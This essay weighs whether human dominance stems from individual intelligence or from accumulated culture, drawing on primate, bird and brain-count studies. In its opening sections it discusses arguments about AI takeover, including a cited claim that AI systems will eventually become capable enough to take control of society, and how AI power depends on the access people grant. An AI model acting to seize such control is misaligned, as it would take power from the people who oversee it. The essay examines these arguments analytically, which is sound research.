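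Two narrower questions have answers. The first is how much power would change now if only ability changed. The second is whether a given level of tools could have been reached at all with less ability. Gloor is mostly concerned with the first, and the human–chimpanzee comparison bears mainly on the second.

### Individual success and the success of societies

Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks that human power comes mostly from sharing and accumulating discoveries, and that this has mattered much more than individual intelligence, though she accepts that intellect helps. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from the intelligence of everyone who lived between them, and from better coordination.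 The most coordination Alice sees might be several tribes meeting occasionally to trade, whereas Bob has banks and instant messaging.

Comparing Alice and Bob shows how much accumulated knowledge and cooperation matter, but because their tools are very different, it can't show how much ability matters when tools are equal. Grace recognizes this limitation and adds that geniuses today live much like average people. Someone twice as clever as anyone else earns a somewhat larger share of society's technology, rather than technology that is twice as good.

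This directly challenges the formula above, which would give the cleverer person twice the power. But salaries measure what a person can buy, and inventors may receive little of the value of their inventions. Trevithick, for example, died poor. Grace herself says that the products of intellectual work go mostly to society. Finding out what ability contributes would require measuring the inventions as well as the salaries.

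She makes a more relevant comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. She argues that people who expect a machine slightly smarter than a human to produce far better weapons by itself are confusing a person with a society, and that their estimate is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". She allows for exceptions where progress depends on a few very able people or where few people work on a problem. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, though their power would still depend on the rights and access people gave them.

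Yudkowsky's paper, written nine years earlier, contains a reply to the factor of a hundred thousand. Humanity's seven billion brains, each with $10^{14}$ synapses active about 100 times a second, perform nearly $10^{26}$ operations a second. He thinks the useful figure is far lower because most people are not scientists, scientists duplicate one another's work, and even at their best they use brains that evolved for other purposes. The chess program Deep Rybka 3, for example, plays much better than Kasparov using only 2.8 billion operations a second.

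The discount is plausible, but Yudkowsky does not quantify it, and performance at chess may not indicate how efficiently people do chemistry. The discount also applies to thinking done now, whereas a modern engineer starts with results that took earlier generations centuries to reach, including many failed experiments. A newcomer would have to get these results from other people or repeat much of the work.

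Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that people will keep building more capable AI systems, because some of the things people want are very hard to achieve, and that at some point these systems will be capable enough to take control. They do not try to show that a machine slightly smarter than one person could overpower everyone. They don't expect corporations to take control, although corporations also outperform individuals, because a corporation contains relatively few people and their interests only partly coincide.

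This reply does not contradict Grace's account of the past. Even if culture produced nearly all of human power so far, a large enough increase in ability could still matter, as it does in the formula whenever tools are plentiful. But Vinding's point about competitors also applies. The ability needed to overpower a society rises as that society's tools improve, so the argument requires AI systems to improve faster than the people and machines that oppose them.

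### Predictions that separate the two views

Both sides expect a lone human without tools to be weak and a modern society to be strong, so examples of either kind don't show which side is right. The two sides disagree about what happens when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

If general ability explains the technological gap between humans and apes, apes should do much worse than humans on many kinds of problem, even when both get the same chance to learn. If humans differ mainly in how well they learn from others, young children should beat apes by a wide margin at copying and communicating, but by much less at working out how objects behave. Researchers can test these predictions by giving children and apes the same unfamiliar tasks.

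The views also disagree about how tools get better. On the culture view, a technique can improve as it passes along a chain of people, even if none of them understands why it works, and a group that loses members or contact with its neighbours can lose techniques without becoming less intelligent. If individual reasoning drives technology instead, improvement should stall when people stop understanding what they are making. Experimenters can run such chains in a laboratory, and archaeologists can look for lost techniques.

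Over longer periods, the ability view predicts that technology advances soon after brains do. Vinding's account allows a long delay, during which people with modern brains have little power until enough knowledge has built up. Dated tools and skulls can show how long the delay was.

Gloor's claim implies that, among people who share the same technology, the gap between the more and less able should widen as tools improve. Grace's claim implies that the gap stays small for individuals, at least in what they can obtain for themselves. A test based on incomes alone would favour Grace's claim, so a fair one also has to count patents, discoveries and the growth of firms and countries.

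AI systems allow a comparison that evolution did not, because developers can change a system's ability without changing its tools and permissions, or the reverse. If ability is the main constraint, a more capable model with the same access should have much larger effects. If access is the main constraint, giving the old model better tools and more authority to use them should make the larger difference.

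## Controlled tests of humans and other animals

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig designed a set of tests to see whether young children outdo apes at most kinds of problem or mainly at learning from others and communicating. Other teams have since used versions of these tests on monkeys and birds.

### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, averaging 10, and lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo. The orangutans averaged 6 years old and lived at a care centre in Indonesia. The children came from a medium-sized German city and were all within two months of two and a half years old. They had been talking for about a year, but they could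 not read and nobody had taught them arithmetic, so schooling could not explain their scores. None of the subjects had seen the tasks before. Each worked alone with a human experimenter for three to five hours over several days.

The battery has sixteen tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other individuals. In most of them, the experimenter sits at a table facing the subject through a window or mesh and hides a reward in one of two or three places. The subject then points to one of the places.

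In the four tasks on space, subjects must remember where two rewards are, follow a reward that moves out of sight from cup to cup, track it when the tray turns, and track it when the cups change places. In the two tasks on quantity, they must choose the larger of two amounts, first in plain view and then after the experimenter adds pieces to one of them.

Three of the four causality tasks also involve a choice. The subject has to pick the cup that rattles, the board or cloth with a bump under it, or the tool that would work, such as an intact strip of cloth with food on it instead of a torn one. In the fourth, the subject gets a stick and has to use it to pull in a reward out of reach.

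To test social learning, the experimenter shows how to get a reward out of a tube and then lets the subject try. In the communication tasks, the subject must use a human's glance, pointing finger or marker to find the reward, show someone which cup holds the reward, and get the attention of a person who may be facing away. The last two tasks, grouped as "theory of mind", test whether the subject looks where the experimenter looks and whether it can tell which cup the experimenter is trying and failing to open.

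The percentages of correct responses were:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence (reward moves unseen) | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition (cups change places) | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use (stick) | 23 | 74 | 38 |
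| Tool properties | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding cues | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing to cups | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

Children and chimpanzees scored about the same on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children got about twice as many right as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that a difference in general processes such as memory, learning or perception should have put the children ahead by the same margin on both kinds of task. They concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, an idea they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this account, adults can do mathematics and engineering largely because those early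 skills let them learn what others had worked out, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

The tie on the physical tasks is partly due to the stick task, which consisted of a single trial and which chimpanzees passed three times as often as children. Without it, the children average 73 percent on the other nine tasks and the chimpanzees 68 percent.

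Guessing also hides part of the difference. A subject that knows the answer on a fraction $k$ of trials, and picks one of two cups at random on the rest, will be right on a fraction

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = 2s - 1$$

By this measure, the children knew which cup rattled on 70 percent of trials and the chimpanzees on 22 percent. The figures were 66 and 36 percent for the bump under the cloth or board, and 42 and 22 percent for choosing the working tool. Guessing can produce correct answers in nine of the ten physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so it narrows the gaps between children and chimpanzees mainly on the physical tasks.

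Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on these three tasks and suggested another explanation for their results, that humans may be better at understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They suspect that this ability evolved for understanding minds and spread to objects later. If this explanation is right, humans have an early advantage in technical reasoning, or reasoning about how objects act on one another. The stick task, the only one of the sixteen in which the subject has to use a tool, is evidence against such an advantage. All of these differences on physical tasks are much smaller than the difference in social learning, where the children scored 86 percent and the chimpanzees 10.

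Bonobos and chimpanzees, which are almost equally related to us, also score differently on the battery. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) compared 34 bonobos with the same 106 chimpanzees. The chimpanzees did better on tools and causality, with about 65 percent correct against 57 for female bonobos and 48 for males. The bonobos did better on theory of mind, with just over 50 percent against about 40. The species did not differ on the other four scales, and both differences held up when the researchers used only 34 chimpanzees matched for age and sex. In the wild, chimpanzees use many kinds of tool and bonobos use very few, so the species with more technology scored higher here, but only on the scale that concerns tools. All of these apes came to their sanctuaries as orphans, so most can have learned little from wild adults,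 which suggests that the differences between the species are partly inherited.

### Monkeys and ravens

Monkeys split off from the line leading to apes and humans more than 20 million years ago, and they have much smaller brains than apes. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) expected monkeys to do worse throughout if bigger brains generally bring better performance. They tested 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons at the German Primate Center in Göttingen on the same sixteen tasks, with more trials and some extra controls. The next table compares their percentages with those of Herrmann and colleagues.

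| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Macaques | Baboons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 | 54 | 69 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 | 67 | 66 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 | 46 | 46 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 | 53 | 69 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 | 59 | 57 |

Chimpanzees beat the macaques on space and causality, and the baboons on causality alone. The difference in causality came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved, and it disappeared when Schmitt and colleagues left that task out. On theory of mind, the macaques did better than both apes. Schmitt and colleagues do not believe that macaques understand minds better than chimpanzees. A monkey can look up by reflex when a person looks up, and it can choose the cup nearest the person's hand without knowing what the person wants. The baboons had also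 taken part in earlier experiments, which may have helped them.

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, tested a much more distant relative of humans. The ancestors of birds and mammals diverged some 300 million years ago. The researchers adapted the battery for an animal that chooses by pecking, and used nine physical and six social tasks, leaving out the one in which apes had to use a stick. The two people who had raised the eight ravens by hand tested them at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one bird stopped taking part during the second round. Scores hardly changed between 4 and 16 months. The ravens did worse than chimpanzees and orangutans on space, slightly worse on causality and communication, and about equally well on quantities and theory of mind.

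Eight birds are too few to establish that ravens and apes are equal. In the statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of a correct choice on the causality tasks are about 45 percent higher than a raven's, but the confidence interval runs from 10 percent lower to roughly two and a half times as high. Pika and colleagues also describe the interaction between species and scale as significant, although its P value of 0.059 is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. That interaction would show that ravens' strengths and weaknesses differ from those of the apes. They have firmer evidence (P < 0.001) that the species differ in some way. When another team gave the battery to four species of parrot that earlier work had found impressive, the parrots performed at chance on all the scales. Pika and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the testers had not raised the parrots.

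Taken at face value, the scores indicate that macaques, baboons, ravens and the great apes have broadly similar levels of ability, but their technologies differ a good deal. Wild chimpanzees fish for termites with stems they have trimmed, long-tailed macaques crack oysters and crabs with stones, and ravens do not habitually use tools. This is weak evidence against a close relation between general ability and technology outside our species, because the differences between these technologies are tiny compared with the gap between any of them and human technology. The species that took the stick task differed more on it than in their average scores. Chimpanzees scored 74 percent, orangutans 38 percent and monkeys zero.

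### Whether the comparison is fair

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that reported a human advantage in social understanding, including that of Herrmann and colleagues. They argue that in all nine, the apes and children also differed in where they were tested, their relevant experience beforehand, how the researchers recruited them and the exact procedure. In eight of the nine, the age ranges did not overlap. They compare this with the intelligence tests that the American army gave recruits a century ago. Immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored better, and one psychologist concluded that the newer arrivals came from less intelligent peoples, rather than that they were less familiar with the language and customs.

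Small differences in procedure can change the results. In one study, about half of the one-year-old children pointed from where they sat at a toy less than two metres away, while none of ten apes gestured towards food six metres away until they had walked right up to it. When Leavens and colleagues placed food at distances close to those used with the children, about half of 166 chimpanzees signalled from where they were.

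This criticism weakens some parts of the 2007 study more than others. The apes lived in large sanctuaries, in close contact with the people who fed them, and the children also sat behind a window. In temperament tests, the apes were bolder than the children, so fear of the situation cannot explain why they did worse. A cage or an unfamiliar setting should also have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks, where they did about as well as the children. But experience of human gestures would help mainly on the social tasks, and the children had spent two and a half years with people who pointed at things for them and showed them how to do things. The pattern that Herrmann and colleagues attribute to an evolved specialisation could therefore come partly from upbringing.

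Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, object to the choice of tasks. Wild apes compete for food and rarely tell one another about things they have noticed, so a chimpanzee has no reason to expect a helpful hint about where food is. Most animals that reliably follow a pointing finger belong to domesticated species or have lived closely with people. Bräuer and colleagues argue that skills such as using tools, following gestures and cooperating evolve separately, each where a species needs it, and that researchers wrongly expect them to occur together because they do in humans. If so, "general intelligence" may not mean the same thing in a raven as in a person. Simone Pika co-wrote both this paper and the raven study, which interprets the birds' even scores as a sign of general intelligence, so the question is evidently open even for people who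 work on both sides.

Animals may respond differently to a human tester, even a familiar one, than to a member of their own species. Pika and colleagues cite an earlier study in which young ravens followed other ravens' gaze at about eight weeks of age, but didn't follow a human's until seven weeks later. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier work with their social tasks, apes did about as well with human partners as with members of their own species. One way to avoid the problem is to leave humans out of the scene. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025), Munro, Allritz and colleagues let fifteen chimpanzees get to know two virtual competitors that preferred different targets, then had them choose a target according to which competitor was present.

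The tasks also have a narrow useful range. All three species in the original study scored at least 85 percent on spatial memory, which leaves little room for a better memory to raise the score. On social learning, all the apes and monkeys scored 10 percent or less, so their scores could hardly differ. The scoring may partly explain this, because in the monkey and raven versions an animal had to use the demonstrator's method and failed if it got the reward in its own way. Adult humans would presumably get nearly everything right, whatever their technical ability. The battery can show that apes and toddlers are similar in some respects, but most human technology depends on abilities beyond its range.

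Even the division into physical and social halves is uncertain. Pika and colleagues describe a later reanalysis that examined which of the children's and chimpanzees' scores rose and fell together. It found a separate factor for spatial tasks but no support for a split between physical and social ability. That removes one reason for treating social skill as a single specialised faculty, though the children's lead on the individual social tasks remains.

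Researchers may also apply stricter standards to apes than to people. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) cites the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that nobody requires proof of imitation or teaching before calling a difference between two human groups cultural, though such proof is usually expected for apes. The complaint is fair, but equal standards would not explain why culture has built up so much more in humans.

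### Where chimpanzees do better than people

The best-known case of a chimpanzee outperforming humans is Ayumu, who lived at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute and had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In one task, numerals appeared at scattered places on a touch screen. When he touched the lowest, white squares covered the rest, and he had to touch the squares in ascending order from memory. At five and a half, Ayumu did this with over 80 percent accuracy and took 670 milliseconds on average before the first touch. In another task, the numerals disappeared after a fixed time. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that he remembered numerals shown for about a fifth of a second much better than university students did.

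Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not, which favoured him just as experience of human gestures favoured the children in Leipzig. Silberberg and Kearns in 2009, and Cook and Wilson in 2010, gave people extended practice at the version in which the numerals appear for a fixed time, and their volunteers reached his level. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) accepts that trained people can match him on five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, but adds that no human had yet shown his combination of speed and accuracy on the harder task, in which the first touch hides the remaining numerals. Matsuzawa, a co-author, attributes Ayumu's skill to a trade-off in which human ancestors lost some immediate visual memory as their brains made room for language. One outstanding animal is weak evidence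 for a claim about two species, and Vinding's remark that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans goes further than this evidence allows.

Martin and colleagues offer a second case, from competitive games. Two players sit at touch screens and each chooses left or right. The "Matcher" wins if the choices are the same and the "Mismatcher" wins if they differ. Suppose the Matcher earns $a$ pieces of food for matching on the left and $b$ for matching on the right, while the Mismatcher earns the same amount for either mismatch. If the Mismatcher chooses right with probability $q$, the Matcher can expect $(1-q)a$ from choosing left and $qb$ from choosing right. Neither player can gain by changing strategy only if these are equal, so

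$$q = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With payoffs of 4 and 1 for the Matcher, the Mismatcher should choose right 80 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, the Matcher should always choose left and right equally often, because the Mismatcher's two payoffs are equal. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The prediction is surprising because it implies that changing the Matcher's rewards should alter only the Mismatcher's behaviour.

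The theory predicts that Mismatchers will choose the right-hand option 50, 75 and 80 percent of the time in three versions of the game. The chimpanzees chose it 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played only the third version. They missed the predicted frequencies by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees also responded faster, in about 660 milliseconds compared with 900 for the people.

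The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Martin and colleagues point out. The chimpanzees played in mother-and-child pairs, for food, and had used touch screens in other experiments, whereas the people played against strangers and could not talk. The chimpanzees also played many more rounds, though they were still closer to the prediction than the people were in their first 400 rounds, the number the people played. The finding that chimpanzees adjusted more strongly to their opponents' past choices comes from an analysis that leaves out a quarter of their sessions, those in which a player chose the same side almost every time.

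Two players can also approach the equilibrium frequencies in a game like this without understanding it, if each keeps count of the other's past choices and responds to whichever has been more common. The result probably shows that chimpanzees are good at noticing and exploiting patterns in a rival's behaviour. This skill is valuable in a society built on dominance, but it contributes little to making things.

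These results count against the idea that humans are better at everything, but a species can do worse on a few tasks and still be more able on average across many.

### Apes in human homes

Gloor guessed that chimpanzees would achieve little even in a society devoted to educating them. A few families and laboratories have run similar experiments, which come closer than any test battery to keeping the culture the same while changing the species. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to spoken requests, and at first she was ahead of Donald in many things, but she never spoke. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising another chimpanzee, Viki, and spent years trying to teach her to talk. She managed about four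 words, none of them clearly. Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, so these results are weak evidence about their ability to learn from people, and later projects used hand signs or keyboards.

The most successful of these apes was Kanzi, a bonobo. He learned to use a keyboard of symbols as an infant, while Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues were trying to teach his adoptive mother to use it. Later, when they gave him hundreds of spoken requests he had not heard before, he carried out about as many correctly as a two-year-old girl did.

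Kanzi also learned to make stone tools. The archaeologist Nicholas Toth and his colleagues showed him how to knock sharp flakes off a stone, and he used the flakes to cut a cord and get at food in a box. He improved with practice and worked out his own method, throwing one stone against a hard floor. His flakes remained cruder than those early hominids made more than two million years ago, though this may have been due as much to a bonobo's short thumb as to its mind.

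Upbringing explains at least part of the gap between apes and children on tasks like following a pointing finger. Leavens and colleagues revisit an earlier study in which eight apes were, on average, worse than children aged two and a half to three at using a pointing finger to find hidden objects. Two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings and did about as well as the children. Bräuer and colleagues accept that such training shows how flexible apes are, but think it reveals little about the abilities apes evolved to use.

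However, none of these apes became much like an older child. Around the age when Gua left the Kelloggs' home, Donald was beginning the development that leads to grammar, arithmetic and eventually the use of almost any tool in the house, and no ape has progressed that far. This supports Gloor's view that access to a culture is not enough without a mind able to take it in. But the evidence comes from a handful of apes, most of which grew up without others raised in the same way. Nobody has given a whole community of apes human teaching for several generations, with tools that suit their hands, which is roughly the case Baumann had in mind. These studies also don't separate general intelligence from particular talents for language and imitation, since an ape weak in any of them would fall behind in much the same way.

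### General ability within one species

Researchers have also tested whether individuals within a species that do well on one task tend to do well on others, as people do. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of such a g factor in mice, dogs, several primates and some birds, where it typically accounts for around 40 percent of the variation in scores. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) add pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. They chose pigeons partly because researchers often give them tasks similar to those they give primates, which makes comparison easier.

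A share of 40 percent is close to the usual figure for humans, but it does not take much to produce one. Many animal studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. If there are $k$ tests and every pair correlates at $r$, this first component accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

If five tests correlate with one another at only 0.25, the first component explains 40 percent of the variance. If the tests are unrelated, it explains 20 percent, and chance correlations will push that higher in a small sample. The correlations themselves are therefore more informative. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Poirier and colleagues pooled hundreds of correlations from studies of non-human animals and found an average of a little under 0.2, which they regard as fairly weak support for general intelligence. With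 five tests correlated at that average, the first component would still explain about 35 percent of the variance.

It is also unclear what the shared factor is. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that the tasks in an animal battery may all depend on one simple process, such as learning to associate a colour with food. An animal that forms associations quickly would then do well on every task without any broader ability. Choosing different tasks can also change the estimate. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* identifies a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical summary until further evidence ties it to other traits. Researchers looked for a link with how readily the dogs explore new things, which goes with faster learning in several species. But a curious dog may do well because it has learned more over its lifetime,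 or because it engages with the test.

If pigeons and mice do have a g factor, it does little to explain technology. The factor concerns only differences within a species, so it can be just as strong in a species whose members all perform at a low level. A higher score also does not always help an animal succeed in its own life. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that better general performance went with lower fledging success in a wild bird. This is a correlation in a single species, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if general ability always helped.

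Researchers have recently looked for the basis of general performance in the brain. Chauvel, Uszynski and colleagues (2025), in *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, compared brain scans of 49 chimpanzees with their average scores on a thirteen-task version of the Leipzig battery. They examined the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Chimpanzees with higher averages tended to show more strongly aligned water movement along the fibres at the front of this band, a rough sign of how well organised the fibres are. The correlation was 0.35, so this measure accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in average scores.

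Chauvel and colleagues tested twenty correlations, using five measures in each of four regions, and only this one passed their threshold of 0.025. Twenty tests at that threshold would produce 0.5 false positives on average by chance alone. Some of the animals had taken the battery years before or after their scan. The average score is a reasonable measure of general performance on these tasks, but averaging assumes that the tasks belong together and cannot show that a single ability underlies them.

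## Brains, tool use and physical effects across species

Arguments about intelligence and power usually compare humans with chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live alongside, yet they don't reshape the landscape to suit themselves, and the cats sometimes kill them. The writer knows of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest or wipes out the less intelligent ones that threaten it. Human dominance may therefore depend on something that separates humans from all other animals, rather than on a general rule that smarter animals dominate.

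Control over other species is hard to study because hardly any animal has it. Tool use varies much more, so it offers a better test of whether technology and intelligence are correlated in other animals.

### Tool use among primates

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) made the largest comparison of this kind in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, or extracting hidden food, such as by digging up a root or opening a nut. They took counts of a fifth behaviour, deceiving other animals, from an existing collection. This gave them data on 62 species. They left out most reports that fitted two categories, such as a new way of using a tool, so that one act would not raise two scores.

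Raw counts would mislead because people see more behaviors in the species they study more. Reader and colleagues therefore plotted the number of reports for each species against the number of published papers about it and drew the best-fitting line. A species' score is how far it falls above or below that line. For example, if the line predicts ten reports of tool use for a species with a thousand papers, that species scores above zero if it has fourteen reports and below zero if it has six.

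Shared ancestry is a subtler problem. Suppose ten closely related species all use tools and innovate because their common ancestor did both, while ten species on another branch do neither. The correlation across the twenty species would be perfect, but the two behaviours would have changed together only once. Reader and colleagues applied the usual remedy, a method called independent contrasts. It compares the two sides of each fork in the family tree to test whether the side with more tool use also has more innovation. Each difference arose after its fork, so each counts as a separate piece of evidence.

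Before the correction for ancestry, all ten correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. Tool use correlated at 0.74 with extracting food, 0.69 with social learning, 0.58 with deception and 0.56 with innovation. A single component accounted for 65 percent of the variation between species before the correction and 53 percent after it. If the five measures were unrelated, it would account for about 20 percent. Observers may be quicker to credit great apes with cleverness, but leaving them out made little difference. The correlations are far higher than the average of just under 0.2 that Poirier and colleagues found among individuals. However, species differ from one another much more than members of one species do, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

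Reader and colleagues interpret the component as general intelligence at the level of species. Tool use is one of the five measures that make up the component, so citing it as proof that intelligence goes with tools would be circular. Laboratory tests provide a more independent check. Across 18 kinds of primate, the component accounts for 36 percent of the variation in an index of laboratory performance, or 23 percent after correction for ancestry. The volume of the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of a primate's brain, accounts for 55 percent of the variation in the component, but only 19 percent after the same correction. Reader and colleagues tried four measures of brain size, and one of them, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, shows no relation to the component.

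Group size had almost no correlation with tool use (−0.05). This counts against the simplest version of the view that larger groups produce more technology, although members of a large group do not necessarily copy one another.

Reports of innovation and tool use are also spread very unevenly across species. According to Lefebvre (2013), *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees alone account for 60 percent of recorded primate innovations, and chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys together account for 96 percent of recorded tool use. Capuchins are South American monkeys whose line separated from that of apes more than 40 million years ago, so frequent tool use must have evolved more than once. Innovation and tool use are also correlated among birds, and crows and ravens stand out for both. But differences in brain size explain only about 13 percent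 of the variation in innovation among bird families, and 13 to 18 percent of the variation in the primate measures after controlling for shared ancestry. Lefebvre concludes that a large brain may be necessary for these behaviours but not sufficient.

The sample is therefore larger than one when the outcome is tool use, and the relation is positive but moderate. The objection that the sample is only one still holds for dominance. Chimpanzees are at or near the top of all these counts, yet leopards prey on them. Using a few more kinds of tools evidently does not give a species control over other animals, and counts of reported tool use don't measure how much each tool achieves.

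### Ability without tools

Some animals can use tools but do not do so in the wild. Rooks, relatives of crows, use them readily in captivity, but nobody seems to have seen wild ones do it. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compares two species with similar brains but different social conditions. Orangutans on Sumatra spend more time together than those on Borneo, so their young have more chances to learn from others. The researchers gave 33 zoo-born animals, 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean, up to seven tasks with physical objects. A Sumatran's odds of solving a task were nearly seven times a Bornean's. At those odds, if half the Borneans solved a task, about 87 percent of the Sumatrans would.

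All the animals had grown up with their mothers in similar zoos, so Forss and colleagues attribute the gap to inherited differences. Sumatrans handled the apparatus more gently and were less inclined to try force. The gap fits the idea that a species with more to learn from others evolves to be better at learning in general. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a 2017 review, also finds support for it.

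In the wild, Sumatran orangutans have a larger repertoire of learned skills than Bornean orangutans, as one would expect if more able animals develop more techniques. But only some wild Sumatran populations habitually use tools, while both species do in zoos. Inherited ability can hardly explain this difference among Sumatran populations. Local food and whether other orangutans nearby already use tools probably matter more.

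### Neurons, hands and fire

Elephants have far more neurons than humans, so they would be far more intelligent than us if intelligence depended on the total number. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted elephant neurons in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014). The figures below are in billions.

| | Whole brain | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
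| Human | 86 | 16.3 | about 69 | 0.7 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 | 250.7 | 0.7 |

Nearly all of the elephant's extra neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and they may be there largely to control the trunk. Planning and reasoning depend mostly on the cortex. An elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours but has only a third as many neurons. Chimpanzees have an estimated six or seven billion cortical neurons, close to the elephant's figure, but elephants are less able with tools than chimpanzees, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.

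Large dolphins do not fit this explanation. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and her colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a member of the dolphin family, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number. The estimate excludes the cerebellum. Counts also depend heavily on the method used. Mortensen's team counted cells in thin slices under a microscope, whereas Herculano-Houzel's team dissolved the tissue and counted the nuclei left in the liquid. Even for the human cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individuals within each study differed by a factor of two or more. Herculano-Houzel doubts the pilot whale figure and expects the true number to be well below the human one.

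If the high figure is right, either the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to general intelligence or pilot whales are highly intelligent but have no technology. The second possibility is hard to rule out because their bodies and habitat make technology difficult to develop. A pilot whale has only flippers and a mouth for handling objects. It cannot light a fire under water, so it cannot cook, bake clay or smelt metal, and it would have trouble keeping a half-finished object in one place overnight. A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* similarly suggests that elephants and killer whales pass on skills but may lack the anatomy to discover fire.

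Anatomy and habitat explain much of whales' lack of technology, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that intelligence leads to technology. Chimpanzees are a much better test because anatomy and habitat constrain them much less. They live on land and have hands, though their short thumbs make precise work harder. They also occasionally come across natural fires, but no wild population has learned to keep one burning.

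### Large effects without much thought

Cyanobacteria are single-celled organisms that use sunlight to split water. They use the hydrogen to build sugars and release the oxygen as waste. At first the oxygen reacted with dissolved iron and volcanic gases, but about 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air. It poisoned many of the microbes then alive and later made animals possible.

In 2018, Stephen Martin and his colleagues described some 200 million conical termite mounds in north-eastern Brazil, each about two and a half metres high, spread over an area the size of Great Britain. Some are nearly 4,000 years old. The mounds are heaps of soil that the termites dumped while digging tunnels. Other termite species build tall nests with air channels, and no termite needs a plan of the whole nest. A worker tends to drop its pellet of soil where it smells that others have recently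 dropped theirs, so small piles grow into pillars and walls.

Beavers have larger brains and adjust their work to the site, but much of their skill also seems to be inborn. In the 1960s, the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers away from adults, and they built competent dams the first time they had running water. When he played them the sound of a stream through a loudspeaker, they piled sticks on it. The longest known beaver dam, in northern Alberta, is more than 750 metres long.

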